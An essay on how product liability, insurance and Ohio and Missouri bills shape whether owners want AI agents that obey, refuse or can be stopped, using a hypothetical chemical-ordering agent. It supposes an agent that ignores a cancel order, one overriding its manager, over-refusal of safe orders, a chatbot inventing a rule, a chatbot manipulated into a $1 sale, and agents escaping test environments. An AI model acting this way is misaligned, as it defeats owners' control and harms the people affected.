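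#### Proving the defect

The driver has no access to the agent's logs or training records. Under the directive, once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the developer to present technical evidence in an understandable form. Trade secrets get some protection, but the defendant can't use them to withhold everything.

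The court must presume that the agent was defective if any of these conditions holds:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The agent breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The harm resulted from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the driver only has to show that a defect is likely, and the court must then presume one. A similar rule applies to whether the defect caused his injury, and he does not have to explain the inner workings of the AI system. The developer can rebut all these presumptions, but to do so it will need records good enough to reconstruct why its agent booked the lorry.

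#### Which losses count

Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for some kinds of loss. If the distributor's load leaked in Europe, some victims could therefore recover much more than others.

| Loss | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The driver's injured lungs and lost wages | Yes |
| The driver's psychological illness, if medically recognised | Yes |
| The driver's private phone and the family photos on it | Yes |
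| The customer company's ruined stock | No, because the victim is a company |
| The distributor's lost sale | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The stranger whom an agent defrauds also gets no compensation under the directive, though other laws may help. For losses the directive does cover, a maker cannot limit its liability to the victim by contract, and states may not cap it. If the agent was defective, the driver can recover in full from the developer even if the manager contributed to the accident. The developer may then seek a contribution from others.

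#### Where this leaves the owner

A distributor that buys a finished agent and uses it is not its manufacturer. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT and remains liable for mistakes in them, but under the old rules. The distributor would become a manufacturer if it developed its own agent, or if it substantially modified a bought one outside the developer's control. A modification generally counts as substantial if it changes what the product does in a way the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment and adds to the danger.

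In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people bring fault-based claims against careless deployers. Courts could have ordered defendants to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it foresaw no agreement. The driver can still sue the distributor under national law, but without these aids, so the developer is easier to sue.

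The product liability directive takes effect through national laws, and many states are late in passing them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished by about August. Twelve other states had drafts, and the law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that it applies from 9 December. Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December, according to Januschewsky. A directive binds states, not companies, so a victim in a late state will generally have to rely on the old national law for now.

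The new rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. But an older product counts as new once it is substantially modified, even if the change comes from an update or from the system's own learning. An agent sold in 2025 could therefore come under the directive after a big enough upgrade.

### An agent that nobody can stop

Suppose the distributor's agent has booked a lorry, and the manager then notices that two products in the load react with each other and tells the agent to cancel. The developer built the agent to complete every confirmed order, so it treats the instruction as an obstacle and the lorry leaves. An hour later, the driver breathes in fumes from the reaction.

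Under the American test, the driver can propose a cheap alternative design in which a stop command outside the model cuts off its access to the order system. Factory machines have had emergency stops for generations, and a jury would probably find it reasonable to expect one here. In Europe, he could argue that the public is entitled to expect a business to be able to halt software that moves dangerous goods. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and if the agent were one, a breach of that duty could by itself raise a presumption of defect.

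The same criticism applies to an agent that repeats a mistake after its owner has corrected it, or one that acts too fast for its stop command to be useful. If the agent can take an order and send out the lorry in 20 seconds, the safer design is to pause for approval before dispatch. In each case, the developer reduces its liability by giving the owner more control.

### An agent that obeys too readily

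Now suppose the manager tells the agent to skip the check, the agent obeys, and the load leaks. The driver can argue that a safer agent would have refused.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia made a similar complaint about a chatbot when they sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated the suits and share the same counsel. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking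 agents'* (2026) reports that the suits also concern agents.

No court has yet ruled on whether these allegations are true. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, that no system can be perfect, and that it would keep adding safeguards with experts' help. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies.

The suits allege breaches of state consumer protection law, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), so they do not directly test when an AI system's design is defective. But someone injured in one of the alleged attacks could bring a design claim on much the same facts, with a chatbot that refused to help as the alternative design. The claim would not require the chatbot to have disobeyed anyone, since the user who planned the attack got what he asked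 for.

The chemical distributor's case is in one respect easier. The developer would argue that the manager caused the accident by misusing its product, but it is highly foreseeable that a manager will cut a corner to please an important customer. If the agent could tell from the order that the goods were hazardous, an agent that refused to book the lorry without a check looks like a reasonable alternative. The claim would be much weaker if the manager had entered a false product code, because the agent would then have had no sign of danger.

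Whether the owner can remove the refusal also matters. New York's courts have considered a similar question about safety guards on machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the guard of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The state's highest court held that the maker was not liable for a design defect, because the employer had substantially altered a safe product. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a worker pursue a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard, since a jury could find that the maker had deliberately built the forklift for use without the guard.

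An ordering agent with a setting called "skip hazard check" resembles the forklift. A distributor that had to break through the developer's safeguards to get the same result would resemble the employer with the moulding machine. That distributor could become liable as a manufacturer under the European directive or as a developer under the AI LEAD Act. The developer is therefore safer if the owner cannot switch off the agent's refusal.

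### Designing for both demands

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because stopping an agent is different from compelling it to act. The developer could let any manager cancel any order at any time, but require a check before anyone dispatches hazardous goods. The distributor would then have full power to halt its agent, but not to direct it. This design allows the agent to refuse openly, but not to override the manager by cancelling the order and writing to the customer. Even if the agent was right about the chemicals, overriding the manager would expose the developer to the complaint that its agent was out of control.

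The design fails when doing nothing is also dangerous, as when the waterworks is short of disinfectant and the agent refuses to send a load because the hazard database is down. A better design might let a qualified safety officer release the load after a manual check, with a record of who released it. This gives the owner back some control, but only through someone who is less likely to be in a hurry. A future claimant could still argue that this design is defective, because a manager might borrow the officer's password.

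Product liability also treats the two kinds of mistake unequally. A driver who is hurt because the agent obeyed has a claim against the developer, whereas refusing a safe load usually leads to a lost sale, which product liability rarely covers. A developer that thought only about defect claims would build an agent that refused too often, but distributors will not pay for an agent that turns away good orders.

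## Why would a liable owner want an obedient agent?

A chemical distributor that may have to pay for leaks has reason to worry that its ordering agent will cause harm nobody asked for, such as loading acid and bleach onto the same lorry because it misread a label. The agent may also refuse safe orders, which costs the distributor sales. Control helps with both problems. Whether the distributor should also want the agent to obey a manager who tells it to skip the hazard check is less clear, and depends mainly on how much of the harm the distributor expects to pay for.

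### What the owner gets from control

The most obvious benefit is fewer accidents. An agent that can book lorries only from an approved list, and only for loads below a set weight, has fewer ways to hurt anyone than one with full access to the order system.

Control also makes costs easier to predict. Suppose one agent causes $100,000 of damage every year, while another usually causes none but has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million disaster. The average damage is the same. A distributor with $2 million in assets can budget for the first agent, but the second could bankrupt it. A limit on what the second agent may ship without approval makes the disaster smaller or less likely.

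Finally, control produces records that help defeat a negligence claim. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, design guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends that agents pause before high-risk operations until a person has reviewed them, and that companies log each approval with the time and the reviewer's identity. It advises against sending every action to a person, because reviewers then approve everything without looking. An approval log helps the distributor only if the distributor acts on what it shows, since six months of entries showing skipped checks would help the injured driver.

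Even a diligent owner can't supervise an agent perfectly. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that a deployer who cannot follow an agent's reasoning can only check its outputs by some other method, if one exists.

### The Hand formula

Negligence law does not demand every possible precaution. The best-known American test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore the previous afternoon. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

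B < P × L

A precaution is required when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Hand thought it fair to require the barge's owner to keep an attendant on board during working hours, so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

The distributor could apply the same test to a human review of every hazardous load. Suppose the review costs $30,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious leak from 5% to 1%, and that a leak does $1 million of harm. The review then prevents $40,000 of expected harm a year (4% of $1 million), so a careful distributor would pay for it. If a better agent had only a 3% chance of a leak without review, the review would prevent only $20,000 of expected harm a year, and the test would no longer require it. An owner can therefore supervise a better agent less, unless the owner also gives it more dangerous work.

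Under strict liability, the distributor would make the same comparison out of self-interest. As Herbosch explains, a business that must pay for all the harm it causes will prevent harm when prevention is cheaper, and otherwise let it happen and compensate the victims. Here the distributor expects to spend $40,000 with the review ($30,000 on the review and $10,000 on the leaks that still occur), compared with $50,000 without it. Under negligence law, the review protects the distributor from claims over the remaining leaks, so the victims bear that $10,000. A distributor that has taken due care has no legal reason to ship fewer hazardous loads, even if each one adds to the risk.

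Courts rarely put real figures into this formula, and nobody knows P precisely for a new agent. The formula is more useful as a description of what a careful owner weighs.

### The share of harm the owner pays

The Hand formula includes all the harm, but a business that cares only about profit considers only the harm it expects to pay for. The share of harm paid is the fraction of the harm to third parties that the owner expects to pay for, given that some harm goes undetected, some lawsuits fail, and the owner may be unable to pay all it owes. Suppose victims trace 80% of the harm to the distributor, 90% of their claims succeed, and the distributor can pay five sixths of what it then owes. Its share is 0.8 × 0.9 × 5/6, or 60%.

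Carelessness can be profitable for an owner that expects to pay for only a small share of the harm its agent causes. If the distributor expected to pay for only half the harm, its expected liability without the human review would be $25,000 a year. The review costs $30,000, so the distributor would save money by negligently skipping it.

The possibility of insolvency can even reverse an owner's preference for predictable costs. The distributor with $2 million in assets could pay no more than $2 million after a $5 million disaster. With a 2% chance of disaster each year, the disaster-prone agent would cost it an average of $40,000 a year, compared with $100,000 for the steady one. Owners who want to stay in business will still avoid the risk of ruin, but a company set up to hold one dangerous agent and few assets might not.

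### When a refusing agent is worth having

The distributor can now compare an agent that obeys every instruction with one that refuses orders that look harmful and sometimes makes mistakes. All amounts below are in thousands of dollars.

Of 1,000 orders, 10 are harmful. Each harmful order earns the distributor 100 and causes expected harm of 200 to other people. Each of the 990 harmless orders earns 20. The refusing agent turns away 90% of the harmful orders and, by mistake, 2% of the harmless ones. For now, a refused order counts as a lost sale.

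If the distributor pays for all the harm, each harmful order the agent carries out costs it 100, so an agent that refuses nine of them saves it 900. The agent's mistaken refusals cost the distributor 990 × 0.02 × 20, or 396. The distributor is therefore 504 better off with the refusing agent and prefers it.

If the distributor pays for 60% of the harm, each harmful order earns it 100 and costs it 120 in expected payments, so refusing nine of them saves only 180. The mistakes still cost 396, so the distributor now wants the agent that obeys.

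| Share of harm paid | Saved by refusing harmful orders | Lost by refusing harmless orders | Net gain from the refusing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −180 | 396 | −576 |
| 60% | 180 | 396 | −216 |
| 72% | 396 | 396 | 0 |
| 100% | 900 | 396 | 504 |

The break-even share is 72%. For the general case, let

- q be the fraction of orders that are harmful,
- r the fraction of harmful orders the agent refuses,
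- m the fraction of harmless orders it refuses by mistake,
- G the owner's profit on a harmful order and g its profit on a harmless one,
- H the expected harm from a harmful order, and
- s the share of harm paid.

The owner prefers the refusing agent when

q × r × (s × H − G) > (1 − q) × m × g

The left side is what the owner saves on harmful orders, and the right side is what it loses on harmless ones. Solving for s gives the break-even share:

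s* = [G + (1 − q) × m × g ÷ (q × r)] ÷ H

With the distributor's figures, s* is (100 + 44) ÷ 200, or 72%. If s* is above 100%, an owner who pays for everything still prefers obedience.

If the distributor pays less than 50% of the damage, it still profits from harmful orders, so it would not want even an agent that refused them without error. Between 50% and 72%, it loses money on harmful orders, but the agent's mistakes would cost it more than refusing those orders would save, so it wants a more accurate agent. At 60%, it would accept the refusing agent if the agent wrongly refused fewer than about 0.9% of harmless orders instead of 2%.

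Human review can give an owner much of the benefit of an obedient agent. Suppose each refusal goes to a safety officer, who spends $1,000 worth of time on it and always releases the harmless orders. The agent refuses about 29 orders, so the reviews cost about $29,000, and the distributor no longer loses $396,000 in sales. The break-even share, above which the distributor pays for enough of the harm to prefer the refusing agent, falls from 72% to about 52%. A distributor that pays for 60% of the harm now prefers the refusing agent, because it can reverse the refusals. This supports owner control without requiring the agent to be obedient.

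Predictable refusals also lose the distributor fewer sales than random ones. If the agent refuses every order that lacks a safety data sheet, the distributor can ask customers for the sheet in advance and lose hardly any sales. It has no such remedy if the agent refuses 2% of harmless orders for no visible reason. An owner that pays for most of the harm therefore wants an agent that it can predict and stop, and that is allowed to refuse, while an owner that expects to avoid paying for most of it wants an agent that obeys.

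### What the calculation leaves out

The manager's interests may differ from the company's. If he earns a 5% commission on profits and pays nothing when a driver is hurt, the agent's refusal costs him about $65,000 in commission. He therefore wants the agent to obey him even if the distributor pays for all the harm. A company in this position wants an agent that follows company rules even when a manager asks for an exception.

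Concern for reputation usually favors refusal. At a share of 60%, losing just over $24,000 more in future business from each harmful order would change the distributor's choice. But customers also leave suppliers who turn away good orders, and they may notice a refusal sooner than a leak in someone else's warehouse.

Criminal penalties have the same effect when the order is illegal, because a director who might go to prison considers the full sentence, whatever the company's share of the harm.

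The calculation also leaves out what the orders are worth to customers. Suppose each harmless order brings its customer a benefit of 30 on top of the distributor's 20, harmful orders bring customers no such benefit, and customers cannot easily buy elsewhere. The mistaken refusals then cost the distributor and its customers 990 in total, more than the 900 saved on harmful orders. A distributor that paid for all the harm would still choose the refusing agent. Herbosch warns more generally that companies that pay for all the harm from AI agents but receive only part of the benefit may use too few agents or invest too little in them. He suggests spreading some of the cost across society through insurance schemes or subsidies.

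### What developers' contracts leave with the owner

The distributor's share also depends on its contract with the developer. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap the company's total liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms. If the distributor pays $5,000 a month for its agent and a leak costs it $1 million, it can recover at most $60,000 from the developer. The cap does not bind the injured driver, who signed nothing and can still sue the developer. But if he sues the distributor, the distributor bears nearly all of the loss.

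Bargaining may not help much. According to CSIS, even large companies routinely accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because only a few firms sell the most capable models.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to cover business customers' losses if someone sues those customers for infringing intellectual property. The promise does not extend to bodily injury, discrimination or harm that an agent does on its own initiative. It can also depend on how the customer uses the product. Microsoft's version, as announced in 2023, covered only customers who used the guardrails and content filters built into its products. A customer that removes such limits to get a more obedient system may lose its protection. Developers' usage policies also forbid some uses, whatever the customer prefers.

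If the developer had to pay for part of the harm, the two companies would want different agents. Suppose the distributor pays for 60% and the developer for 40%. The refusing agent costs the distributor 216 but saves the developer 9 × 200 × 0.4, or 720. The developer could offer a discount of 300 to customers who leave the refusals switched on, and both would gain. Herbosch doubts that such private bargains are reliable, partly because nobody can fully predict what an AI agent will do. If a contract makes the distributor pay for all the harm, the developer no longer has a reason to offer the discount, though the distributor has more reason to want refusals itself.

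### Insurers retreat

Insurance lowers the owner's share of the cost of harm. If a policy pays 90% of every claim for a fixed premium, the owner pays for no more than 10% of the harm and has little financial reason to want an agent that refuses harmful instructions. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer can reduce it by charging careful owners less, but it must first find out who is careful. CSIS reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, how customers govern those models, or whether the controls customers describe exist.

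Most business policies used to say nothing about AI, so they covered AI losses by default. Insurers call this "silent AI", and *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that it worries them because one error can lead to thousands of identical claims. For example, a miscalibrated AI inspection system on a production line can pass an entire faulty batch. A fault in a widely used model could cause claims from thousands of unrelated businesses at once, and insurers' usual method of pooling risks only works when the risks are independent. A July 2026 study from an insurance start-up, written with researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI and cited by CSIS, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced.

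In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

- One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
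- One removes only personal and advertising injury.
- One removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a company's products and completed work.

*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents, quotes a wide definition of generative AI that covers any trained system able to "create content or responses". An ordering agent that writes to customers would almost certainly qualify. If the distributor's insurer adopted the first exclusion, the distributor might have to pay the injured driver itself. The insurer and the distributor could still argue over whether the leak arose out of the AI or out of the manager's order to skip the check.

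W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and trustees. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant's allegation alone could be enough to remove cover. It also excludes claims about a company's AI policies and procedures. A company that supervises its AI carefully would lose cover just as a reckless one would, so it gets no discount for control.

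By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. S&P Global names AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American among the insurers that asked. Insurers with permission to exclude AI damage don't necessarily do so, and AIG said it had no current plans to. In July a Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, found a divided market with no clear standard. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reported that the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned a month later that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

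Agents also create a problem for cyber insurance policies, which insurers wrote with human attackers and users in mind. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording after agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped test environments and attacked other companies. CSIS notes that a policy defining a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover a rogue agent's actions. ISO confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

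An insurance exclusion affects rich and poor owners differently. A distributor with ample assets must pay for more of the harm itself, so it has more reason to control its agent and to accept refusals. A distributor with $300,000 in assets can pay only 15% of a $2 million claim. Its victims lose the insurance money, and it has little more to fear from a $2 million accident than from a $300,000 one. CSIS stresses that owners may instead stop using agents, since many businesses will not do what they cannot insure.

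### Cover for agents that stay within limits

Some insurers now sell the cover that others are removing. CSIS lists specialist policies with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer, and says Beazley asks structured questions about AI governance before providing cover. Munich Re's aiSure policy pays when a system's performance falls below a level agreed in advance. This directly rewards predictability, because the customer and the insurer have to agree on what normal behaviour is.

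Cowbell, an American insurer of small and medium-sized businesses, will offer a policy for companies that use AI agents from January 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy's triggers include an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval, or failing to operate within established controls. An owner that never set a scope or required an approval would struggle to show that its agent had violated either. The policy may also cover the usage charges an agent runs up when it gets stuck in a loop. Cowbell's *Press Releases* add that its underwriters assess how observable and autonomous a customer's AI is, and how the customer governs it.

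These triggers fit an agent that overrides its instructions better than one that obeys a bad order. An agent that skips the hazard check because an authorized manager told it to has stayed within its scope. Cowbell's triggers also include unsafe outputs, which might cover the leak, but the distributor would have a weaker case than if the agent had skipped the check on its own. If insurers paid only for departures from instructions, owners would bear the cost of bad instructions and have more reason to want an agent that questions them.

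The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties insurance to certification. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched with $15 million from investors and planned to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. In July 2026, AIUC described its standard, AIUC-1, in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The standard calls for safeguards that keep an agent within its authorised scope, limits on the tools it can use, and logs of what it does. It also calls for outside experts to test at least every three months whether the agent can be made to take unauthorised actions.

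In AIUC-1, however, human approval for sensitive actions is only a supplementary control. Systems that flag risky outputs for human review and mechanisms for real-time intervention are both optional. AIUC advised the Board that staff should be able to pause an agent or revoke its permissions, and that companies should test whether this works. But it treated approval before an action as one choice among several, alongside spending limits and automated monitoring.

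An agent certified under AIUC-1 should also decline some instructions, because the standard calls for safeguards against harmful outputs, requests outside the agent's purpose, and catastrophic misuse, including with chemicals. An insurer has good reason to want this, since it earns nothing when the agent follows the distributor's hurried orders and may have to pay for the leaks.

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance. It acknowledges a commercial interest in certification. Lenient certificates could bring in customers, but AIUC would then lose money on insurance claims caused by badly controlled agents.

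Promising control can also put an owner's insurance at risk. *AI Blind Spot*, by the law firm Taft, describes a company that had not fully explained to its cyber insurer where it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. After a breach in an area without it, the insurer sued to cancel the whole policy. A distributor that tells its insurer that a safety officer approves every hazardous load should make sure that the officer does approve every one.

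### Has liability changed how companies run their agents?

There is little direct evidence that liability makes owners want more obedient agents. The clearest changes in AI products that Americans for Responsible Innovation describe followed bad publicity. In December 2021, Amazon's Alexa suggested that a child touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. Amazon changed the software soon after the story reached the news. Two years later, users got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a car worth about $70,000 for $1. The chatbot quickly went offline and got new safeguards. In April 2025, a support chatbot at the coding company Cursor invented a rule that customers could use only one device. Many cancelled their subscriptions, and Cursor apologised, issued refunds and promised to label replies written by AI.

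None of these companies had lost a lawsuit over the incident when it made its changes. Fear of a lawsuit may have played a part, but embarrassment and lost customers are enough to explain the changes. Air Canada did lose a case in 2024, after its chatbot misinformed a grieving passenger about discounted fares. The tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told customers, but ordered it to pay only 812 Canadian dollars, which would hardly cover a redesign.

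Approval steps and logs are also weak evidence that liability makes owners want control, because companies have other reasons to want them. An agent that deletes its owner's records or overspends its owner's budget harms the owner even if nobody sues. The AWS guidance mentions compliance but presents approval mainly as a way to catch bad decisions.

American courts have also imposed little liability on companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that tort law has had limited application to software, and that the makers of self-driving systems escaped liability in most cases before August 2025, when a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash. Lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but from a small base. A lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal says most AI lawsuits so far have concerned matters such as copyright, privacy, discrimination and statements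 to investors. A company could respond to nearly all of them without changing how it supervises an agent.

Insurers' filings are better evidence that businesses take the threat of liability seriously, but insurers have mostly responded by refusing to cover the risk. It is uncertain whether they will eventually make owners more careful. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study CSIS discusses, found that cyber insurance had largely failed to make policyholders more careful. Cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance the criminals.

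Fire and car insurance have a better record. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still shape building rules. Car insurers paid for crash tests that have influenced vehicle design for decades. The results of a building inspection or a crash test stayed valid for a while. An insurer can test an AI agent in much the same way, but the developer may replace the underlying model the following week. AIUC wants companies to reassess an agent after any such change, and this would help if companies complied. Cowbell's policy does not start until January 2027, so there are no claims under it yet from which to judge whether better-controlled agents cause fewer losses, or whether their owners pay lower premiums.

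## Which laws order owners to keep control?

Courts and insurers push owners toward control indirectly, by making accidents expensive, but a legislature can order it directly. Bills in Ohio and Missouri would have made owners responsible for harm caused by their AI systems and required them to keep those systems under control. Three bills in Congress would give control to developers, network operators, users or the federal government. None of these bills has become law. The EU has enacted a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, but its negotiators agreed in 2026 to delay that duty until at least December 2027.

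A duty to keep control can require supervision, a means of stopping the agent, or obedience. If the chemical distributor has to supervise its ordering agent, someone must watch what the agent does and correct it. If the distributor has to be able to stop the agent, it needs a working switch. If it has to make the agent obey, the agent must dispatch the unchecked load when the manager says so. A distributor whose agent openly refuses the manager's order can still meet the first two duties, but not the third. Most of the bills require only supervision or a switch.

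### Ohio's bill

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, links liability to control most directly. It makes any direct or indirect harm from an AI system the responsibility of "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", even if someone misused the system. Owners must also keep "proper oversight and control measures" over any system that could reasonably be expected to affect people's welfare, property or public safety. Failing to supervise one may count as negligence.

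The bill defines an owner as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over an AI system". The distributor is clearly an owner. The developer probably is too, because it created the agent. Even the manager might be one, since he has some authority over the agent, and he would then have a personal duty to supervise it. The bill does not specify how several owners would divide the duty or the damages.

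The bill also leaves unclear whether an owner who supervised carefully would have to pay. The responsibility clause does not mention care, so it seems to impose strict liability. But if owners were strictly liable, the separate clause on negligent supervision would add little. A court might decide that the first clause only makes a person answerable for the machine, and that the victim must still prove carelessness. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, the official summary by Strohacker (2025), describes users as liable for harm but does not settle the point.

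Another clause covers systems that companies describe as "aligned", "ethically trained" or "value locked". Such a label does not "on its own" excuse anyone or reduce their liability, and owners must still show that their safety features and risk controls match the harm the system could do. For example, a distributor might dismiss its human reviewers because the developer advertises that its agent refuses dangerous orders. If the agent then misreads a product code and a load leaks, the advertisement is no defence. Test results showing that the agent refuses nearly all dangerous orders would be better evidence, because the clause only rules out relying on the label. An owner may therefore use an agent that refuses dangerous orders, but can't rely on the agent's good character instead of supervising it.

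The bill also makes it harder for a company to avoid paying damages by putting a dangerous agent in a subsidiary with few assets. A victim could seek damages from the parent company after showing that it had deliberately underfunded the subsidiary to escape them.

Claggett told the Ohio Capital Journal (*What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025) that courts must blame the human, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supports the bill because he thinks a company could otherwise deploy an AI system and then blame its "AI agent" for the damage. TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, objects that the bill covers almost any software that follows rules. It also calls the liability clauses an "existential risk" for developers and considers them unnecessary because product liability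 already covers defective designs.

Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, praises the bill but agrees with TechNet that its definition of AI is too broad, since it would include spellcheckers and GPS navigation. He would exempt open-source developers and require companies to disclose how they modelled risk, instead of telling them in general terms to prioritise safety. He disagrees with TechNet about product liability, which he says generally does not cover software. American courts are divided on this, so TechNet cannot safely assume that existing law is enough. TechNet's complaint about breadth is stronger, although the duty of oversight applies only to systems that could foreseeably affect people or property, which excludes most spellcheckers.

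Critics outside the hearings worry about losing investment. The Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea* predicts that money and talent will move to states with lighter rules, such as Utah and Texas.

Claggett promised to narrow the definition of AI. But the legislature's page for Ohio *House Bill 469* lists only three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, and no vote. A year later, Trau reported that Ohio was unlikely to pass AI rules before its December deadline (*Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, 2026).

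### Missouri's two bills

Representative Scott Miller's original text of Missouri House Bill 1746, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, has the same definition of "owner", rule on responsibility and duty of oversight as the Ohio bill. In February 2026, a House committee rewrote the bill as the *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, replacing the word "owner" with "deployer" but keeping the definition word for word.

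More importantly, the committee expressly placed the duty of oversight on developers as well as deployers. This makes sense for an agent whose faults only the developer can correct. The committee's definition of a developer excludes anyone who gives their software away under an approved open-source licence.

The committee also let companies prove that they had supervised properly by following Missouri's standards for managing AI risk or, where Missouri had none, the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Under this voluntary framework, companies should assign responsibility for AI systems, identify and measure their risks, and have a way to deactivate systems that depart from their intended use.

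A company that followed the standards would owe no punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as punishment, and would be safe from criminal liability, even if it had been grossly negligent. Suppose a jury would otherwise award the injured driver $1 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. If the distributor had followed the standards, it would owe only the $1 million. It would still have some financial reason to prevent leaks, and would gain a strong reason to document its compliance. The risk is that a company could document its compliance thoroughly while nobody watches the agent.

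The rewritten bill is less clear about misuse. It makes the deployer or user responsible for harm when someone misuses the system, but then says that a user's misuse does not by itself make the deployer liable. If the manager told the agent to skip the hazard check, the distributor could argue that he was a user who misused the system, and that it owed nothing unless someone proved its own negligence or a design defect. Miller's original text gave that protection only to developers and manufacturers.

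A new clause bars deployers and developers from using AI as the basis for conduct the law prohibits. The distributor could not escape a ban on certain mixed loads by letting software book them. An agent that refused to book them would help the distributor comply, but the clause does not require one.

The committee approved the rewritten bill 10 to 0. Nobody spoke against the original version at the hearing, according to the bill summary, the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*. One supporter, the attorney Elizabeth Kayser, wrote in the Missouri House of Representatives' *Witness Appearance Form* (2026) that people should be "always in control" and always accountable for the damage AI does. But the bill died when the session ended in May. Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026) attributes the failure of the state's broader AI bills to pressure from the Trump administration and fear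 of losing federal broadband money.

The White House's best-documented intervention concerned a different bill, Senate Bill 1012, in which Senator Joe Nicola had combined a version of the same Act with rules on deepfakes and chatbots. Two fellow Republicans stalled it because an executive order from President Trump opposed "onerous" state AI laws, and they feared that Missouri would lose broadband funds. One of the bill's doubters called the threat to rural broadband "a big deal" (St. Joseph Post, 2026).

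Nicola then called the White House, he told Mitchell (2026) for *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI*. Alex Meyer, the White House director of intergovernmental affairs, told him that the bill was overly broad, that some penalties were "a bit steep", and that it might restrict developers too much. Nicola disagreed but offered to soften the bill for developers, and was soon working on its eleventh version. "Strong-arms" seems exaggerated, since Nicola made the call, though fear of losing funds had already stalled his bill.

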